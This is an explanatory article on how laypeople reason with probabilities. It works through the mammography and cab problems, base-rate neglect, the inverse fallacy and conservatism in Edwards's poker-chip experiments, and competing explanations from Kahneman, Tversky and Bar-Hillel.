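# Bayesian reasoning among laypeople: base-rate neglect, its causes, and the effects of training and practice

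## The rule and the problems used to test it

Bayesian reasoning means revising a belief in light of new evidence by the amount the laws of probability require. The rule for doing so is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century British clergyman. To test how well people reason this way, psychologists mostly use short word problems. In a typical problem, participants read how common a disease is and how accurate a test for it is, then say what a positive result means. Participants are often laypeople, meaning they have no professional training in statistics or the problem's subject, though many have degrees.

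The best-known problem concerns screening for breast cancer. It is so standard that *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* likens it to drosophila, the fruit fly used in much of genetics research. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, reproduces the following version. Among forty-year-old women at routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The chance of a positive mammogram is 80% for a woman with breast cancer and 9.6% for a woman without it. One of these women has a positive mammogram. How likely is she to have breast cancer?

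Readers who have not met the problem before may like to write down a figure before going on. The answer is about 7.8%.

### Three ways to reach the answer

The answer to the question is a conditional probability, written P(A|B), which is the probability of A given that B is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines it as the probability that A and B are both true, divided by the probability that B is true. For the woman in the problem, this is the share of positive results that belong to women with cancer.

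Four quantities come up in every problem of this kind, and medicine has its own names for them.

| Term | Meaning | Name in medicine | In the mammography problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prior | How common the hypothesis is before the new evidence | Prevalence | 1% |
| Hit rate | Probability of the evidence when the hypothesis is true | Sensitivity | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Probability of the evidence when the hypothesis is false | 100% minus the specificity | 9.6% |
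| Posterior | Probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in | Positive predictive value, for a positive test | 7.8% |

With H for the hypothesis (cancer) and D for the data (a positive mammogram), the base rate is P(H), the hit rate P(D|H), the false-alarm rate P(D|not H) and the posterior P(H|D). Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H|D) = P(H) × P(D|H) / [P(H) × P(D|H) + P(not H) × P(D|not H)]

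The numerator is the probability that a woman has cancer and tests positive: 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The denominator adds to this the probability that she has no cancer but tests positive: 0.99 × 0.096 = 0.09504. The sum, 0.10304, is the total probability of a positive result. Dividing 0.008 by 0.10304 gives 0.078.

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of people instead of probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, use a population of 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer. Of those 10, 8 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the about 103 positive results come from women with cancer, which is again 7.8%.

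| | Positive | Negative | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 95 | 895 | 990 |
| All | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

The table also shows why the posterior differs from the 80% hit rate. Both start from the 8 women who have cancer and tested positive, but the hit rate divides them by the row total, the 10 women who have cancer, while the posterior divides them by the column total, the 103 women who tested positive.

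A third method uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, here 0.80 / 0.096, or 8.33. Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio gives 8.33 to 99, or roughly 1 to 12, which is again a probability of 7.8%. Unlike the long formula, this method keeps the likelihood ratio, which describes the test, separate from the starting odds, which describe the woman before she took it. A positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by about eight, but they start so low that cancer is still unlikely.

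The first solution used a probability format, in which each percentage refers to its own group. In this problem, 80% of the women with cancer test positive, as do 9.6% of the women without it. The second used natural frequencies, which are counts from a single population. These counts include the base rate, because the 8 positive results came from 10 women with cancer and the 95 came from 990 women without it. If a researcher instead recruited 100 women with cancer and 100 without, and counted the positive results in each group, the counts would not be natural frequencies. The researcher would have fixed the size of the groups, so the counts would not show that cancer is rare. Natural frequencies also make it easier to see the nested sets in a problem, which are groups contained within other groups. The 8 women with cancer and a positive result belong both to the 10 with cancer and to the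 103 with a positive result. The two formats are mathematically equivalent, but far more people solve the problem when it is presented in natural frequencies.

### One test, two populations

The posterior depends on the base rate, so a manufacturer cannot state a single posterior for a test. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health institute, made this point about rapid antigen tests during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Testergebnisse richtig einordnen* ("Interpreting test results correctly"; Lein, Leuker, Antão and colleagues, 2020) presents the institute's example, in which the test detects 80% of infected people and gives a negative result for 98% of uninfected people.

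Suppose a town tests everyone when 5 people in 10,000 carry the virus, a base rate of 0.05%. The test detects 4 of the 5 carriers and gives a false alarm for 2% of the other 9,995 people, or about 200. Of the 204 positive results, 4 are right, so the posterior is 2.0%. Now suppose a clinic tests only people with symptoms, 10% of whom have the virus. Of 10,000 such patients, 1,000 carry it and 800 of those test positive, as do 180 of the 9,000 uninfected patients. The posterior is 800 out of 980, or 81.6%.

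The test is the same in both places, and a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 40 (80% divided by 2%). It raises the odds of infection from 1:1,999 to about 1:50 in the town, and from 1:9 to more than 4:1 in the clinic. After a negative result, the chance of carrying the virus is 0.01% in the town and 2.2% in the clinic.

Lein and colleagues used 80% as a cautious upper limit for the hit rate. They estimated that only about 80% of samples from infected people contain any virus, partly because of swabbing mistakes. Manufacturers at the time quoted hit rates of 90% to 98%, but they had measured them on samples in which a laboratory test had already found the virus.

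The base rate can be harder to determine than the accuracy of the test. Universität Wuppertal's *Die Verlässlichkeit von COVID-19 Schnelltests*, a chapter on the reliability of the rapid tests, points out that the 2% figure holds only when people take the test at random. Someone who takes it because of a cough belongs to a group with a higher base rate. Mandel raises the same difficulty about mammograms, since the 1% describes forty-year-old women in general and a particular woman may know things about herself that put her risk above or below that. If those facts made her risk 3%, the same positive result would mean a 20% chance of cancer. No sample of women exactly like her exists, so she has to choose among imperfect base rates. The word problems give one base rate and nothing else about the woman, so a person who gets one wrong has failed at a simpler task than a real patient faces.

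### Ways of going wrong

Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate too little weight, or none, in judging the posterior. Giving it no weight amounts to treating cancer and no cancer as equally likely at the outset. Mandel calculates that the posterior would then be 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.096), or about 89%.

Another error, the inverse fallacy (Villejoubert and Mandel, 2002, *The inverse fallacy*), leads people to answer 80%. The problem asks for the probability of cancer given a positive result, but they give its inverse, the probability of a positive result given cancer.

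*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) describes the two errors as intertwined. They overlap because a person who answers 80% also gives the base rate no weight, but only the 89% answer uses the false-alarm rate. If the mammogram gave false alarms to half of all healthy women, a person who ignored only the base rate would answer about 62% instead of 89%, while a person who reversed the condition would still answer 80%.

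The two errors can push estimates in opposite directions, although both make them too high in the medical examples. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015) uses a problem about a factory with two suppliers. Supplier A provides 30% of the material, and 15% of it is defective. Supplier B provides the rest, of which 10% is defective. The question is how likely a defective item is to have come from A. In 1,000 items, A accounts for 45 defective ones and B for 70, so the answer is 45 out of 115, or 39%. Reversing the condition gives 15%, which is much too low, while ignoring the base rates gives 60%, which is much too high. Researchers have since catalogued several other wrong rules that people apply to such problems.

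Conservatism is a different kind of error, in which people revise a belief in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. A woman who thought her risk was 1% and raised it to 3% after the positive mammogram would be conservative, while one who raised it to 80% would have overshot. The standard word problem is poorly suited to detecting conservatism, because an experimenter has to record a belief before and after the evidence to measure how much it changed. Participants give only one figure, after the evidence, and the experimenter assumes that they previously believed the base rate in the text. Mandel finds that assumption odd in a field whose main claim is that people ignore base rates, and would prefer to call the single-answer problems "statistical inference" rather than "Bayesian reasoning". The objection to the label is fair, but 80% is still a wrong answer to the question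 in the text.

### Conditional probability and if-then logic

Psychologists also use "conditional reasoning" to mean the logic of if-then statements. The experiments on mammograms and suppliers are about conditional probability. The two are easy to confuse, especially because the mammography problem usually states its hit rate in a sentence beginning with "if".

In logic, the task is to decide what follows from a statement of the form "if p, then q" and a second fact. *Reasoning With Conditionals About Everyday and Mathematical Concepts in Primary School* gives the arithmetical example that if the sum of two whole numbers is odd, then their product is even. Someone told that the sum is odd can conclude with certainty that the product is even, an inference called modus ponens. Someone told only that the product is even cannot conclude that the sum is odd, because 4 and 6, for example, have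 an even product, 24, and an even sum, 10. Drawing that conclusion anyway is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

That fallacy and the inverse fallacy both come from reading a condition backwards. Suppose mammograms never missed a cancer, so that "if she has cancer, the result is positive" was always true. A positive result still would not prove that a woman has cancer, because healthy women get positive results too. By Bayes' rule, raising the hit rate from 80% to 100% raises the posterior only from 7.8% to 9.5%.

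The backward step is invalid in logic, but the probability of its conclusion may be low or high. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* describes an account on which modus ponens depends on P(q|p) and affirming the consequent on P(p|q), so people may accept the backward step when P(p|q) is large. A patient with symptoms and a positive antigen test has an 81.6% probability of having the virus, so "it is probably the virus" is a reasonable conclusion, although the inference has the form of a fallacy.

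It is an open question how far the two subjects overlap in theory. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* describes a long debate over what probability to assign to an if-then sentence. One proposal is that the probability of "if p, then q" is P(q|p). Another is that the sentence is true whenever p is false or q is true. For "if this woman has cancer, her mammogram will be positive", the first proposal gives 80% and the second gives 99.8%, because the sentence is then false only for the 2 women in 1,000 who have cancer and test negative. Bayesian word problems avoid this dispute because they give the 80% as the proportion of women with cancer who test positive, which makes clear which conditional probability is meant.

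### What "never studied probability" can mean

A common explanation for wrong answers is that people never studied probability. That could mean that they weren't taught it at school, took no university course in it, or never use it at work. Someone can fit some of these descriptions but not others, such as a lawyer who may have drawn probability trees at school and not thought about them since.

Numeracy is skill with everyday numbers, proportions and percentages, and researchers measure it with a short test. A good bookkeeper can be highly numerate without having heard of conditional probability.

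Few studies record which of these things their participants lack. *Measuring people’s covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* reports that its 229 participants, all German students training to teach mathematics, had no prior training in probability. Half of them were at the University of Regensburg. *An Eye-Tracking Study of Statistical Reasoning With Tree Diagrams* tested 24 students from the same university. It reports that most had no deeper knowledge of conditional probability, but that all of them knew probability trees and two-by-two tables from high school. Many of the future teachers had probably met the same material at school, and "no prior training" probably means none at university. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* reports that three of its 48 participants had heard of Bayes' theorem and had only a rudimentary knowledge of it. It says that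 some participants "may have had" statistics training, without saying how many, and that any such training did not cover Bayesian statistics.

Hoffrage and colleagues are among the few who asked participants about prior instruction. After the test, they asked most participants to raise a hand if they were familiar with this kind of task and had received instruction in it. About 5% of the executives and 10% of the management undergraduates did. A raised hand could mean a single lecture or years of practice in a job. The last 91 students answered written questions instead. Of these, 63 had heard of Bayes' rule, 35 of them at school and 27 at university, and 18 could explain it. The share of business students who count as having studied the subject is therefore a tenth, a fifth or more than two thirds, depending on the question.

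## From 1954: experiments with chips drawn from bags

The American psychologist Ward Edwards built a research programme on recording people's beliefs before and after each piece of evidence. In 1954 he published a review of economists' theories of decision making and urged psychologists to test them by experiment. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, trace his method to his training in psychophysics, a field in which participants judge long series of sights or sounds. Edwards likewise had people judge long series of evidence, so one person could supply hundreds of estimates.

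The US Air Force paid for much of this work, which Edwards did at the University of Michigan. In *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, Edwards (1965) explained why the work mattered to the Air Force. Military systems had sophisticated ways of gathering information, but displayed it to a commander, who decided what it meant. If commanders inferred too little from the evidence, the whole system would respond too weakly.

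Edwards's group began with a complicated task. In *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference* (1966), Phillips, Hays and Edwards showed people dots on a simulated radar display. Each dot could fall in any of twelve sectors, and people had to judge which of four states was producing the dots. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction but by much too little. The task's difficulty might have caused this, so the group looked for the simplest task they could find.

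### The bag task

*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments with two types of bag filled with poker chips, and Edwards's 1965 report describes what appears to be the first of them. Each bag held 100 chips, mostly red in one type and mostly blue in the other, with the proportions reversed. The experimenter told a student what the proportions were and how many of ten bags were of each type, then chose one bag and showed 20 draws from it, returning each chip before the next draw. After every chip, the student estimated how likely it was that the bag was mostly red. Five male undergraduates each went through this 24 times, making 480 estimates per person. The experimenter did not tell them how accurate their estimates were.

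Suppose half the bags hold 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other half hold the reverse, and twelve draws from one bag produce 8 red chips and 4 blue. The odds that the bag is mostly red start at 1 to 1. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from a mostly red bag as from a mostly blue one, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. The 4 blue chips cancel 4 of the red ones, leaving odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so 104 red chips and 100 blue ones would justify the same confidence.

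People's answers are far lower. In a follow-up with 15 male students, Edwards and Mary Ann Swain calculated what mix of chips would have made the students' answers correct. Students who gave probabilities answered as though the 70/30 bags were about 55/45, which means an answer of 69% for 8 red and 4 blue chips. Those who stated odds aloud answered as though the bags were 56/44 (72%), and those who set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds answered as though they were 57/43 (76%). Twelve people who used a logarithmic scale in Phillips and Edwards's published study did better, with answers equivalent to 85%. In the experiment with five undergraduates, the students answered between 80% and 90% when the evidence justified more than 99.9%.

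Four of the five undergraduates were also consistent, giving similar estimates whenever the evidence was similar. Their estimates fitted a simple rule of multiplying the starting odds by the correct likelihood ratio raised to a power below one. Phillips and Edwards found that the degree of conservatism did not depend on the starting probabilities or change as more chips appeared.

### Misreading, combining or holding back

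One explanation is that people misjudge how strong the evidence from each draw is. A 70/30 bag gives exactly 8 red chips in 12 draws about 23% of the time, and a 30/70 bag does so less than 1% of the time. Someone who underestimates this difference will see 8 red chips as weaker evidence than it is. Researchers tested this explanation by asking people how often each bag would produce each result. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, reviewed these experiments and reported that people expected the results to be more evenly spread than they are, and that those with more accurate expectations also revised their beliefs more accurately. In *Subjective Sampling Distributions and Conservatism* (1968), researchers also showed people samples to teach them what each bag produces.

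Edwards objected that most of these tests had asked about whole samples. To judge how often 12 draws will include 8 red chips, a person has to combine the draws, so a mistake could come from combining them rather than from misreading any single chip.

Lawrence Phillips separated the two in his doctoral research, which forms a chapter of Edwards's *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966). Six editors of Michigan's student newspaper took part. A computer had counted how often each of 30 pairs of letters began or ended a word in their editorials. "TH", for example, was about twelve times as common at the beginning as at the end. The editors first estimated this ratio for every pair. They then saw ten pairs at a time, drawn from an imaginary bag of word beginnings or one of word endings, and after each pair gave odds on which bag they came from.

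Phillips compared the editors' odds with the correct odds, calculated from the computer's counts, and with the odds given by applying Bayes' rule to the editors' own ratios. The editors' odds were about a twentieth of the correct ones for word beginnings and less than a thousandth for word endings. The odds calculated from their own ratios fell in between, which suggests that the editors both misjudged the pairs and combined them badly. This result depends on Phillips's correction for the editors' tendency to overrate beginnings. Before the correction, one set of calculated odds pointed to the wrong bag.

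Edwards concluded from such results that people should judge each piece of evidence and a computer should combine those judgments. In his simulation of a military warning system, this arrangement produced more than twice as much certainty as the next best. Nobody knew the correct answers in that simulation, so it could not show that the extra certainty was justified.

The remaining explanation is that people reach a suitable belief but hold back from stating it when it is extreme. Some students were asked to answer in odds because odds have no upper limit, while probabilities cannot exceed 100%. After three draws, students who stated odds aloud were 43% more accurate than those who gave probabilities, and students with the logarithmic scale were 60% more accurate. By the twentieth draw, these advantages had shrunk to 22% and 24%, respectively, and all three groups were still conservative.

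Du Charme ran a sharper test with 26 male students. They saw a series of heights drawn either from American men (average 68.2 inches) or from American women (average 63.0 inches), and gave odds after each one. Their answers were close to correct up to odds of about 10 to 1 and too cautious beyond that. They were too cautious even after a single very telling height, when the odds started at 1 to 1 and there was nothing to combine it with. The same height also moved students less when the odds were already high, although it was equally strong evidence. Neither misreading the evidence nor combining it badly would produce this pattern.

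Yet when Du Charme started the students at 100 to 1, they revised well until the odds were nearly 1,000 to 1, so they were not simply avoiding large numbers. They seem to have resisted moving too far from where they began. This account fits the bag experiments less well. Drawing two more red chips than blue from a 70/30 bag justifies odds of about 5 to 1, within the range Du Charme's students handled correctly, but someone who treats the bag as 55/45 would say 1.5 to 1.

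Edwards remarked that his students behaved as though they did not believe what the experimenter had told them about the bags. Such distrust may be sensible outside the laboratory. According to *The importance of being conservative* (1978), people often cannot tell whether the assumptions behind a calculation hold, and caution then protects them from overconfidence. For example, if two witnesses have talked to each other, the second adds less evidence than multiplying the likelihood ratios implies. In the bag task the experimenter had stated the assumptions, so this defence of caution applies only if people brought their usual caution to the task.

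### The verdict of 1967

Cameron Peterson and Lee Beach reviewed the field in 1967, covering 110 articles and more than 160 experiments. The experiments dealt with estimates of averages, spread and correlation as well as with chips. According to Lejarraga and Hertwig, Peterson and Beach concluded that probability theory and statistics could be the basis for psychological models of how people draw inferences. They described people as intuitive statisticians. Edwards had already written in 1961 that a person, "or rather, college student", makes a fairly good statistician, who gets the direction of a change right but the amount wrong.

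This favourable verdict is compatible with conservatism, because a person who says 70% when the answer is 97% has still picked the right bag. Whether the error matters depends on the decision. With 70/30 bags, someone who will act only when 95% sure needs a lead of 4 chips of one colour under Bayes' rule. If they treat the bags as 55/45, they will wait for a lead of 15.

### Weak and strong evidence

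Phillips and Edwards found less conservatism when each chip carried less information, and with the weakest evidence people overreacted instead. For the twelve people who used a logarithmic scale, Edwards reports the power to which they in effect raised the correct likelihood ratio. A power of 1 matches Bayes' rule, a lower power indicates conservatism, and a higher power indicates overreaction. The other columns below are calculated from that power.

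| Actual mix | Power | Mix people acted on | Correct answer, 8 red and 4 blue | People's equivalent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 1.42 | 57/43 | 69% | 76% |
| 70/30 | 0.52 | 61/39 | 97% | 85% |
| 85/15 | 0.32 | 64/36 | 99.9% | 90% |

The mixes differ greatly, but people treated them as nearly the same. Anyone who gives every chip a middling weight will overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The pattern is less clear among the six newspaper editors, who did the same task as a warm-up. Phillips paid them for accuracy and told them after each series which bag was right. Their average powers were 0.89, 0.99 and 0.72, and individual editors' powers ranged from 0.27 to 2.27.

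*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at the University of Siena, also used weak evidence. Its 379 participants each received ten signals about which of two possibilities was true. One group saw balls drawn from an urn. Two others read a story about a series of thefts with two suspects, in which each informative clue named one of them. In every group, an average of 45% of signals pointed to the truth and 30% pointed the wrong way, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The other 25% were uninformative because they were equally likely under either possibility.

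People overreacted to the informative signals. A single chip from a 60/40 bag also has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, yet Edwards's five undergraduates were mostly conservative with 60/40 bags, so a fixed boundary between weak and strong evidence cannot explain both results. One difference is that Albertazzi and colleagues measured each revision from the person's previous answer, so caution in earlier rounds was not counted again in later ones.

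People often changed their estimates after uninformative signals, although they should not have. In the urn version, they did so 64% of the time after drawing a white ball, which was uninformative. In one version of the story, they did so 76% of the time after a clue that mentioned neither suspect, such as a sketch that could have been either man. Many went back to exactly 50%, even after earlier clues had strongly favoured one suspect, and used 50% as their new starting point when the next informative signal arrived. This resembles base-rate neglect because it discards what was already known.

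Resets were somewhat more common with the story than with the urn, but the difference was not statistically significant when Albertazzi and colleagues compared people with equally lopsided evidence, so the story alone may not explain them. The contrast was clearer within the story, where resets almost disappeared when a plain message that there was no new information replaced the irrelevant clues.

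### How both errors can be true

Conservatism and base-rate neglect sound like opposites, but Bayes' rule has separate places for the starting point and the new evidence. In logarithms, the rule is an addition, and a and b here stand for the weight a person gives to each:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

A person who follows Bayes' rule has a = 1 and b = 1. Base-rate neglect means that a is below 1, and conservatism means that b is below 1. The same person can show both.

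If someone gives half weight to both the prior and the evidence, neglecting the prior has no effect in the bag task with equally common bags, because the prior odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero. Half weight on the evidence turns 30 to 1 into about 5 to 1, so the person answers 85% instead of 97%, which looks like conservatism. In the mammography problem, the same weights give 22% instead of 7.8%, which looks like base-rate neglect. The prior is so lopsided that underweighting it raises the answer more than underweighting the test result lowers it. Half weights are not enough to produce the common answer of 80%, so something else must also affect answers to that problem.

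Lejarraga and Hertwig point out that random error could also produce both patterns. Noisy estimates tend to drift towards the middle of the scale, which looks like conservatism when the correct answer is 97% and like base-rate neglect when it is 7.8%. Four of Edwards's five undergraduates were consistent, which suggests that noise was not their main problem.

The kind of problem also matters. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* presents data collected in 1988 from 48 people who each solved 12 problems with the same structure. Some problems were about urns, and the rest were about a hit-and-run accident in which a witness names the colour of the cab. The average base rate was 15% and the average hit rate was 77.5%. Each problem described either a single ball or witness, or three that agreed. The ranges below cover average answers to differently worded versions.

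| | One piece of evidence | Three pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 38% | 88% |
| Average answers, urns | 38–44% | 36–41% |
| Average answers, cabs | 60–77% | 71–84% |

In the urn problem, two extra balls barely changed people's estimates, which is extreme conservatism. In the cab problem, the same people largely ignored the base rate after one witness but came fairly close to the correct answer after three. The average estimate after a single ball was good partly by accident, because it combined people who repeated the base rate with people who gave higher answers.

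The study's explanation is that people have limited attention, and give more of it to the base rate in urn problems and more to the evidence in witness problems. On this account, a and b in the formula above always add up to 1, while Bayes' rule needs them to add up to 2. If this limit were general, people who neglected the base rate more should be less conservative.

Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) could look for such a link in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* because they measured both errors in each person. A single answer after a single draw cannot separate the two errors, because a small change could mean that someone underrated the evidence or had a firmer prior belief than the experimenter assumed. Nor is it enough to record the prior as a single figure. Two people may both expect a bag to be one-third red, but one is fairly sure of a mixture while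 the other thinks the chips are nearly all red or nearly all blue. After one red chip, the first should expect 43% red and the second more than 70%.

In Howe and colleagues' first experiment, 107 people drew bar charts showing how likely they thought each possible share of red chips was, from 0% to 100%. They drew one chart before seeing any chips, another after seeing 4 red and 1 blue, and a third after seeing as many more as they wanted. The researchers then estimated how much weight each person gave their first chart and how many chips' worth of evidence they used. Most people ignored their first chart almost completely, and many were also moderately conservative. The two errors had no apparent link, which counts against a strict trade-off between them.

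Nobody had told these participants what the bag was likely to contain. If a person's first chart was nearly flat, their second would look much the same whether they used the first or ignored it. The two follow-up experiments are more informative because Howe and colleagues gave people an explicit prior. Neglect was weaker in these experiments, although most participants in the first still showed some neglect and some conservatism.

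## From 1972: base rates ignored in judgments about people and cabs

In a 1974 article in *Science*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rejected the favourable verdict of 1967. They argued that people judge probabilities by a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which often work but sometimes cause severe and systematic errors. Lejarraga and Hertwig found 15,159 citations of the article by August 2020, against 497 of Peterson and Beach's review. One of the experiments behind the article, about engineers and lawyers, appears in a paper on prediction that Kahneman and Tversky (1972) issued as a research bulletin and published in a journal the following year.

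### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told volunteers that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professionals and written a short sketch of each. One group of 85 people read that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Another group of 86 read that it held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then saw the same five sketches, supposedly picked at random from the pool, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. (Half of each group judged how likely he was to be a lawyer, which made no difference.)

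One of the men was Jack, who was 45, married with four children, careful and conservative. He had no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Nobody can calculate the correct probability that Jack is an engineer, because nobody knows the likelihood ratio, R, which is how much more often such a sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this problem by comparing the two groups. The correct odds that Jack is an engineer are 70/30 × R for the group told that 70% of the men were engineers, and 30/70 × R for the group told 30%. Dividing the first by the second removes R and leaves 5.44, however strongly the sketch suggests an engineer. If the 30% group gives a probability of 50% for a sketch, the 70% group should therefore give 84%.

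The average answers were 50% and 55%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and for every sketch the answers were closer to complete neglect of the base rates than to Bayes' rule.

Another sketch described Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and motivation, whose colleagues liked him. Kahneman and Tversky wrote it to contain no clue about his profession, so the correct answer was the base rate, 30% in one group and 70% in the other. The median answer was 50% in both. In the last question, about a man picked at random with no sketch, the median answers were 30% and 70%. People understood the base rates and used them when they had no other information, but stopped using them when given even an uninformative description.

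Later experiments with worthless sketches gave mixed results. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, acknowledge that one team found people relying entirely on the base rate under apparently similar conditions. In most studies, a worthless sketch weakened the influence of the base rate but did not eliminate it.

### Resemblance in place of probability

Kahneman and Tversky called the shortcut behind these answers representativeness. On their account, a person asked how likely Jack is to be an engineer compares the sketch with their picture of a typical engineer and a typical lawyer, then reports the strength of the resemblance as if it were the probability. The base rate plays no part, because the number of engineers in the pool does not affect how much Jack resembles one. Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, make the same point with a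 man called Steve, who might be a librarian or a farmer. Adding more farmers to the population raises the probability that Steve is a farmer without changing how much he resembles one.

The engineer-lawyer results fit this account but do not show that people were judging resemblance. To test whether they were, Kahneman and Tversky used a description of Tom W., an intelligent but uncreative student who liked order, made corny puns and had little sympathy for other people. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A second group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The two groups' average rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

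A third group estimated how many students each field had. The correlation between these estimates and the likelihood ranks was −0.65, which was negative because the sketch happened to fit small fields. More than 95% of the psychology students thought that Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students also distrusted the evidence. The sketch supposedly came from a type of personality test that, by their median estimate, would identify the right field only 23% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky do not record what statistics these students had taken, but graduate students in psychology had probably studied some probability.

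People should rely more on the base rate when the evidence is weak. In a follow-up with five new sketches, some people read that students like themselves got 55% of such predictions right, and others read that the figure was 27%. Those who read the lower figure were less confident in their first choices (56% against 70%), but their rankings were no closer to the base rates.

### The cab problem

Representativeness can only explain base-rate neglect when the case can resemble a stereotype. The cab problem, a version of which appeared above in the comparison with urns, has no personality sketch or stereotype. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, 85% of the cabs in a city are Green and 15% are Blue. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Blue. The court tests the witness under similar conditions, and the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the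 time. Participants are asked how likely it is that the cab was Blue.

Of every 100 cabs, 15 are Blue, and the witness would call 12 of those Blue. The witness would also mistake 17 of the 85 Green cabs for Blue. Only 12 of the 29 cabs that the witness would call Blue are Blue, so the probability that the cab is Blue is 41%, and it is more likely to be Green despite the testimony.

The most common answer, and the median, is 80%. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15%. As with the engineers, people used the base rate when they had no other information.

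An answer of 80% could come from either of two mistakes. One is ignoring the base rate, which gives 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20), or 80%. The other is the inverse fallacy, which here means repeating the witness's 80% hit rate. The two mistakes give different answers in the mammography problem but the same answer here, because the witness is equally accurate for both colours.

Tversky and Kahneman also asked a separate group how likely the witness was to say "Blue". The usual answer was 15%, but the correct answer is 29%. Those who answered 15% used the base rate but forgot that the witness would sometimes call a Green cab Blue.

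### Relevance and causes

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel proposed a rival explanation: people ignore base rates because they seem irrelevant. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) sets it out in full, and she published it in a journal in 1980. In her account, people rank each piece of information by how relevant it seems and base their answer on the most relevant piece, combining two only if both seem equally relevant. Information seems more relevant if it concerns the particular case, as a witness's report about this cab does, or if it suggests a cause. People ignore the mix of cabs in the city, on this account, because it does neither.

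Bar-Hillel tested about 1,500 people on some 45 problems. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University who answered during their entrance exams, so they had good reason to try. In her version of the cab problem, 36% of people answered 80%, and only about 10% gave an answer close to 41%.

To test whether people can combine two uncertain facts at all, Bar-Hillel added a second witness, who was 70% reliable and contradicted the first. The first witness alone suggests 80% and the second alone suggests 30%. Of 27 people, 14 answered 55%, halfway between, and all but one answered between 50% and 60%. Averaging is the wrong method, and the correct answer with the base rate included is 23%. But people did use both witnesses, so the need to combine two facts does not by itself explain why they ignored the base rate.

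Another of Bar-Hillel's problems used only general statistics, with no witness or description of an individual. In it, 80% of young adults are married, and the suicide rate is three times as high among single people. Participants had to estimate how many of 100 suicides in this age group were by single people. The correct answer is 43, but the most common answer was 75, which would be right if half of young adults were single. Neither statistic is more vivid or personal than the other, so vividness can't explain the error. Bar-Hillel argued that people use the difference in rates because it suggests that being single has an effect, while the proportion of single people seems coincidental.

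If this is right, people should give more weight to a base rate when it suggests a cause, and less weight to evidence about the particular case when that evidence is vaguer than a witness's report. The problems below test both predictions. All use the same numbers, and the correct answer is always 41%.

| Problem | Base rate | Evidence | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cabs | 85% of cabs are Green | An 80% reliable witness says Blue | 80% |
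| Accident record | The fleets are equal in size, but Green cabs have 85% of accidents | The same witness says Blue | 60% |
| Two motors | One motor has caused 85% of past breakdowns | A device that is right 4 times in 5 points to the other motor | 40% |
| Intercom | 85% of cabs belong to one company | The victim heard an intercom, which 20% of that company's cabs have and 80% of the other's | 48% |

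The accident record suggests that Green drivers are careless, which makes any given Green cab more likely to be the culprit. Changing that one sentence reduced the median answer by 20 points. The intercom problem keeps the original base rate but makes the evidence less specific, because the victim did not see the cab's colour.

The medians make the effect look more dependable than it was. Bar-Hillel wrote five problems with the same structure and numbers as the motor problem but different stories. Their medians ranged from 38% to 75%, and in three of the five the most common answer was still 80%. A median near 41% also does not mean that people applied Bayes' rule, because widely scattered answers can have the same median.

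Better evidence for the role of causes comes from the psychologist Icek Ajzen, whose 1977 experiments Tversky and Kahneman describe. People estimated how likely a student was to have passed an exam, given a pass rate of either 75% or 25%. When the rate described the students who took the exam, the average estimate was 34 percentage points higher with the 75% rate than with the 25% rate. When it described a sample that a researcher had deliberately filled with passes or failures, the difference was only 12 points. The pass rate among the students who took the exam indicates how hard it was, but the rate in the researcher's sample reflects only how the sample was picked. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the two kinds of rate should have had roughly equal effects on the estimates.

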